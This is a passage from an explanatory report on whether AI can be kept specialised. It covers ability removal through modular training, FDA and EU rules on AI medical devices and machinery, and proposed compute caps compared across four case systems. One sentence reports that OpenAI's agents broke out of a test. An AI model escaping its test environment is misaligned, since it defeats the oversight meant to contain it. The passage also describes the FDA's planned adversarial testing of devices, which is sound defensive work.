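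The method works despite missing labels because the reserved part, once it has begun to specialise, also absorbs most of what the network learns from similar unlabelled text. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the unwanted ability. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent as many.

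Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model a removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 versions of the model. A developer could give a virology laboratory the virology module and leave it out for everyone else. In models with up to five billion parameters, the results stayed close to those of filtering, which needs a separate training run for each version.

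Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. They also don't know how their method interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Like Shilov and colleagues, they measured loss on text rather than success at dangerous tasks.

### Removing one topic or keeping one field

There is moderate evidence that developers can remove one topic from a general model. Several groups have done so with different methods, and they tested both the unwanted topic and the abilities they wanted to keep. The main doubts are whether this works in much larger models and for topics that overlap with useful ones.

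There is little evidence that developers can keep one field and remove everything else, which is a different task from removing a few fields. In the modular models of Roland and colleagues, four fields can be removed, but together they had only 1 per cent as much training data as the core, which learned from web pages, scientific papers and code. The core stays in every version, so even a model with all four modules off is general.

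A developer could filter the training data down to one field, but that amounts to training a narrow model from scratch. The model may then fail to learn skills that depend on simpler ones from outside the field, as the parity puzzle illustrates. A medical assistant also needs ordinary English and arithmetic, and someone would have to decide how much of each to leave in.

Checking that a model has only one ability is also harder than checking that it has lost one. To show that a model has lost virology, researchers need good tests of virology and a sample of tests for other abilities, whereas to show that it can do only Python, they need to look for everything else it might do. They could start with the most dangerous subjects, but a good result on those would not establish that the model was narrow.

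### Many skills or one method

Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model's intelligence is many separate skills or a single method that it applies to every subject. How hard it is to keep only the model's abilities in one field depends on the answer. A single method would make strong narrow systems harder to build.

Some evidence suggests that a model's skills are separate. Deleting DeepSeek-R1's science experts hurt its performance in science but not in mathematics, and removing medicine from the training data barely affected performance in distant subjects. However, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) locates specialisation in particular neurons within and across experts, so deleting whole experts may be too crude.

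Other findings suggest that models use some of the same components for different subjects. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a few experts that stay the same whether the input is mathematics, code or ordinary text. Without them, DeepSeek-R1 repeated itself and could no longer reason. A developer who wants a working medical model therefore has to keep those experts, even though they also serve other subjects.

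Both descriptions may be partly right. A model may store its knowledge of each subject separately but use the same machinery for language and reasoning in all of them. If so, developers could remove a model's knowledge of virology much more easily than its ability to understand a virology textbook. A model that kept only medicine would still have that ability, because it needs the same language and reasoning skills to work with patients' records.

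## Whether rules can hold a system to its purpose

Developers can't yet reliably restrict a general model to a single field, so a specialised product built on one stays narrow only if somebody limits its use. Medical device law in the United States already does this for software, and European law applies a similar idea to many kinds of AI. Some campaigners want to go further and restrict which systems developers may build.

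### Intended use and planned changes

A company that wants to sell a medical device in the US must declare the device's intended use, which covers what it does, who uses it and for which patients. On the 510(k) route, which nearly all AI devices take, the new device must have the same intended use as an earlier one, and any differences in technology must not raise new issues of safety or effectiveness.

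The declaration still binds the company after the product goes on sale. In a clearance letter from December 2025, the FDA says a company needs a new clearance if it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that skips this step is selling what the law calls an adulterated and misbranded device.

These rules suit a hip implant better than software that improves every few months. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. In 2019 the agency proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Under such a plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has accepted the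 plan, the company can make those changes without another review.

A plan for a mammogram reader might allow retraining on images from a new X-ray machine. It could not allow the company to add lung cancer detection, because that would change the intended use. A company can still widen a system's scope, as Aidoc did, but each new purpose needs its own clearance.

### UpDoc's two parts

UpDoc is a phone app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a "Conversation Service", which talks with the patient, and a separate "Clinical Service", which presumably calculates the doses. The app works like this:

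1. A doctor enters a treatment plan, with the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target for blood glucose, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do about symptoms.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. A glucose meter can also send readings directly.
3. The software applies the doctor's rule to these data.
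4. The app gives the patient the next dose, or tells them to eat something sweet, contact the doctor or seek urgent help.

If the patient reports a symptom the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention. A single adjustment can't change the dose by more than 20 per cent unless the doctor sets a different limit.

The conversational part may be able to talk about anything. It has no authority to choose a dose, but it can still cause a wrong one by recording the wrong facts. In an invented example, a doctor's rule raises the dose by 10 per cent if three morning readings average more than 130. A patient reports 118, 122 and 126, which average 122, so the dose should stay at 20 units. If the app records the last reading as 226, the average becomes 155 and the dose rises to 22 units, even though the calculation is correct. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent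 and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies this kind of error as the main risk of the design. The 20 per cent limit restricts the effect of a single mistake, but four 20 per cent increases would double the dose, so the doctor's overall maximum matters too.

The FDA compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator that patients operate with a keypad. According to the FDA summary, the company did no clinical testing for the clearance. It tested the software and its security, and ran a usability study in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. These tests are reasonable evidence that the dosing rule works as written and that people can operate the app, but they don't show whether patients' diabetes improves.

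UpDoc's plan for changes lets the company add new insulins, languages, ways of entering data and some dosing features, such as adjusting for the carbohydrates in a meal. The FDA decision summary mentions six categories of change but lists only five, and the company's own summary also lists five. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. None of the five categories mentions replacing a language model, so the company would have to judge whether a replacement could significantly affect safety and therefore needs a new clearance.

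### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced its clearance on 25 June 2026 and described the product as the first medical software with patient-facing language models. Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service had written that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive the same thing after August, when UpDoc's announcement was already public.

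The FDA's records support only part of the company's claim. The *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry confirms the clearance, dated 23 December 2025, and classifies UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator. The decision summary and the clearance documents describe chat and voice but do not mention a language model or generative AI. Innolitics notes that press reports in 2024 said UpDoc used several language models, including GPT-4. In June, however, Innolitics could not tell whether the company's announcement concerned the version cleared in December or a later one.

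The FDA has cleared a device that converses with patients, and its maker says that language models do the conversing, but the public records don't show that the FDA assessed a language model. The agency may call a device generative only when generative AI performs the medical function under review, which in this case is a calculation by fixed rules. That would explain the discrepancy, but it is an inference, because the records don't address the question. Either way, the clearance is not a precedent for a language model that chooses treatment.

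### The FDA's discussion paper

A device that writes its own medical advice would be much harder to review than UpDoc, because nobody can test every possible question and answer. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, explores how the agency might review such devices. The FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not settle whether the agency would need new legal powers.

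The paper grades risk by how independently the software acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives these examples from it:

| What the software does | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
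| Acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

A maker can't lower the grade by adding "talk to your doctor" to a specific instruction. Advice to patients may rank as riskier than the same advice to doctors, because patients are less able to check it. The grade would also depend on how a conversation develops, since a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence each position on the grid would require.

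The FDA would judge a generative device's competence by borrowing from the way physicians qualify. Medical students sit exams, work under supervision and remain subject to checks afterwards, without being tested on every patient they might meet. A device would first answer many test questions on medical knowledge, calculations, handling uncertainty and recognising emergencies. One of the ten proposed areas is whether it stays within its purpose. Testers would try to draw it outside its field with hostile prompts, emotional pressure and long conversations, and a device that refused too many proper questions would also fail.

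The maker would then confirm these results in settings closer to real care, using one or more of five methods:

- running the device on old patient records
- running it alongside real care with its outputs hidden from staff
- having it talk to actors who play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its answers on real cases
- following patients forward in a trial

The comparison with physicians is only partly convincing. An exam predicts a doctor's performance because a person who can answer hard questions can usually handle easier ones in the same subject. Language models are less consistent. When Wu and colleagues changed case details that should not have mattered, some systems gave worse advice. The FDA's proposed tests include rephrased questions and repeated runs, which should expose some of this inconsistency.

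### When the supplier changes the model

Many medical companies will rent a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Google. If the developer updates the model, a device that uses it can change without the device's maker doing anything. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model alone, so an update could make the original test results out of date.

The discussion paper suggests that suppliers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential files on their models, including commitments to announce updates. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that drug regulation has a similar arrangement, in which a gel capsule maker can disclose its ingredients to the FDA without revealing them to the drug company. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to take part. A medical company could also require a fixed version of the model in its contract, but this works only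 until the supplier withdraws that version.

The other safeguard is to keep testing a device after it goes on sale. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the original tests, and independent clinicians might review a sample of the device's real answers. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies, strongly favours this exchange because it would cut the cost of getting to market and catch failures that no earlier study could predict.

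A small sample would miss many problems, though. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harmful answers from 1 to 2 per cent. If clinicians review 100 answers, they have about a 13 per cent chance (0.98<sup>100</sup>) of seeing no harmful ones. They would need to review roughly 800 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, if they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. At 100 a week that would take about two months, while patients received the worse advice. Automatic tests could run thousands of questions overnight, so it makes sense to run them before an update reaches patients and to keep clinicians' reviews for problems the tests don't cover.

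### After the October deadline

The FDA took comments until 19 October. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500, which gave conflicting advice. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that they came from patients, health-care providers and device companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading risk by independence and consequences, but asks the FDA to refine the scheme and not to apply it to software that isn't legally a device.

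The next step may be slow. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Congress could act sooner. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft by Senator Bill Cassidy that would divide oversight of AI health products between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology, and let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. The bill is at an early stage, with comments open until 1 December.

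### Health advice outside device review

None of this affects software that isn't legally a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, patient records and general healthy living. It has also excluded some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

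That last exclusion could cover many of the assistants that answer doctors' questions. It depends on whether a doctor *can* check the reasoning, though a busy doctor may not. Makers can also design products to fit the exclusions. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling paperwork or following up on established guidelines. The Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that one marketing claim can change a product's legal position even if the technology stays the same.

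Consumer chatbots are a larger gap. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and McCarty (2026) observed in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that generative AI had largely escaped the FDA's control until then. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are still outside the FDA's control. The same article cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who had used language models had used one for mental health, and an expert who warns that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

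UpDoc, an app that applies a doctor's own rule, went through review, while a person who asks an ordinary chatbot how much insulin to take may get an answer that no regulator has examined. Device law applies according to the purpose a company declares for its product, so a narrow medical product is easy to bring under it. A general product can give medical advice without having a medical purpose. If review costs much more than avoiding it, the law may perversely encourage companies to sell general assistants instead of specialised devices.

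The FDA has also relaxed some controls. Its TEMPO pilot exempts certain digital health products from authorisation before sale while their makers collect data on real patients. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI in general. It regulates systems by their intended purpose and also sets rules for general-purpose models. A system's intended purpose is defined by the maker's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system counts as high-risk if its purpose falls in certain areas, including recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers. In the Act as first adopted, these products included medical devices that need an outside assessment.

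The Act closes one gap that US device law leaves open. If a hospital uses a general chatbot to sort emergency patients, it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose and takes on the legal duties of a high-risk system's maker, even if the developer declared no medical purpose. But the rule depends on an organisation that regulators can find, so it does little about a patient who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis at home.

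Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply to systems in the listed areas from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The EU's AI Act has placed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, such as documenting their models. The European Commission's guidelines from that year treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. They make exceptions for large but narrow models, such as those for speech transcription or weather modelling. Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must test for serious dangers and reduce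 them.

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes responsible for a new general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the threshold is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far more than a medical start-up would normally need. The start-up still has to meet the rules for its product's intended purpose.

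Construction equipment comes under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. Manufacturers must design for the machine's intended use and for reasonably foreseeable misuse. A control system with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not take the machine beyond its "defined task and movement space". This comes close to making a self-driving excavator's operational design domain a legal requirement. A self-driving machine must either work in an enclosed area or detect nearby people and obstacles, and a supervisor must be able to stop it remotely.

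An independent body must also assess self-evolving systems that use machine learning for a safety function, such as stopping the excavator when someone approaches. Manufacturers may dispute whether this requirement covers a network that stops learning before they sell it. The Regulation has an advantage over rules for chatbots because an excavator's permitted area can be drawn on a map, and an inspector can see whether the machine leaves it.

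### Proposals to limit development

Rules about use come too late if the danger begins inside a laboratory, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. Aguirre therefore proposes capping computing power at 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a system and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for running one. He would also apply stricter rules to systems that combine more of the three properties he considers dangerous. Keep The Future Human predicts that under such caps companies would invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised. To enforce the caps, Aguirre wants the US government to fund security mechanisms built into AI chips.

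The campaign group ControlAI goes further in *A Narrow Path* (2024). Its plan would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would license advanced AI development and restrict how generally intelligent a system may be. They would also ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, including narrow ones that a limit on general intelligence alone would allow.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky criticised in 2012, published a draft treaty in 2025. It would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and require monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup>. An international body could exempt activities in fields it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100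 chips. If each chip manages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the prohibited level, so a small unregistered cluster would pose little threat.

A fixed limit on computation weakens as methods improve. If developers needed half as much computation each year for the same result, then after five years 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what takes 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. The MIRI draft would therefore restrict some AI research as well. This restriction would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since research can be done on paper, and it could obstruct work on specialised systems that use the same methods.

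### Four cases

These laws and proposals rely mainly on three tests. A compute limit forbids training that uses more than a set amount of computing power, a breadth test forbids models that can work in many fields, and a use test allows any model but only for purposes that have been reviewed. A test misclassifies a system if it forbids one that the test's supporters want to keep or allows one that they fear.

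The number of operations in training is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The table applies this to the models from which Google made the two versions of MedGemma, and to Evo 2, a biological model that learned from DNA.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, smaller version | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 1.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
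| Gemma 3, larger version | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The larger Gemma, which can discuss nearly any subject, took almost the same amount of computation as Evo 2, which works only with genetic sequences. A compute limit therefore can't separate the general model from the specialised one. MIRI's limit would forbid both and allow the smaller Gemma, which is also general. Aguirre's limit would allow all three.

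| Case | Compute limit of 10<sup>24</sup> | Breadth test | Use test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein predictor | Allows AlphaFold, but could forbid a much larger successor | Depends on how regulators count tasks | Allows it |
| Fine-tuned medical language model | Allows the smaller MedGemma and forbids the larger | Forbids both | Allows both for reviewed purposes |
| Robot model trained across machines | Allows it, unless it starts from a large general model | Depends on whether regulators count tasks or fields | Allows it on approved machines and sites |
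| Dangerous biological design tool | Allows it if it is small | Allows it | Allows it for declared research |

The compute limit works least well for the medical model and the biological tool. It treats two versions of MedGemma differently although both are general, and it permits a small program that could help someone design a pathogen. Exemptions would not necessarily fix this. If MIRI's international body exempted medical technology, a developer could train a large general model, call it medical and keep all its other abilities. The exemption would therefore need its own test of how broad a model's abilities are.

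A breadth test would consistently exclude MedGemma, and a strict supporter of specialised AI would accept the loss of a useful medical model. But the test may misclassify AlphaFold, which Bengio and colleagues call general-purpose because of its many uses. It has the same problem with the robot model, because a controller that has learned to dig, lift and load on a dozen machines does many tasks, although it can't write a letter. Regulators could avoid both mistakes by counting fields instead of tasks, if they could agree where one field ends. Even then, the biological tool would pass easily, because the test is designed to allow narrow tools.

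The use test works best for the robot model, because an inspector can visit its machines and sites. It also keeps the protein predictor and the medical model available. It is weak at controlling copies, since anyone who downloads MedGemma can ignore its intended use. From Aguirre's point of view, it also misses any dangerous model that its developer hasn't yet put to use. A biology company could honestly declare that its design tool is for vaccines, and a thief could use a stolen copy for something else.

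So all three tests can miss the biological tool, although it may be the most dangerous of the four systems. A rule that treats biology separately can catch more such tools. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Evo 2 would have been far above that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a small dangerous model could have stayed below the threshold anyway. Evaluators would have to test small models directly for the dangerous ability, and the makers would have to control who can obtain a model as well as its stated uses.
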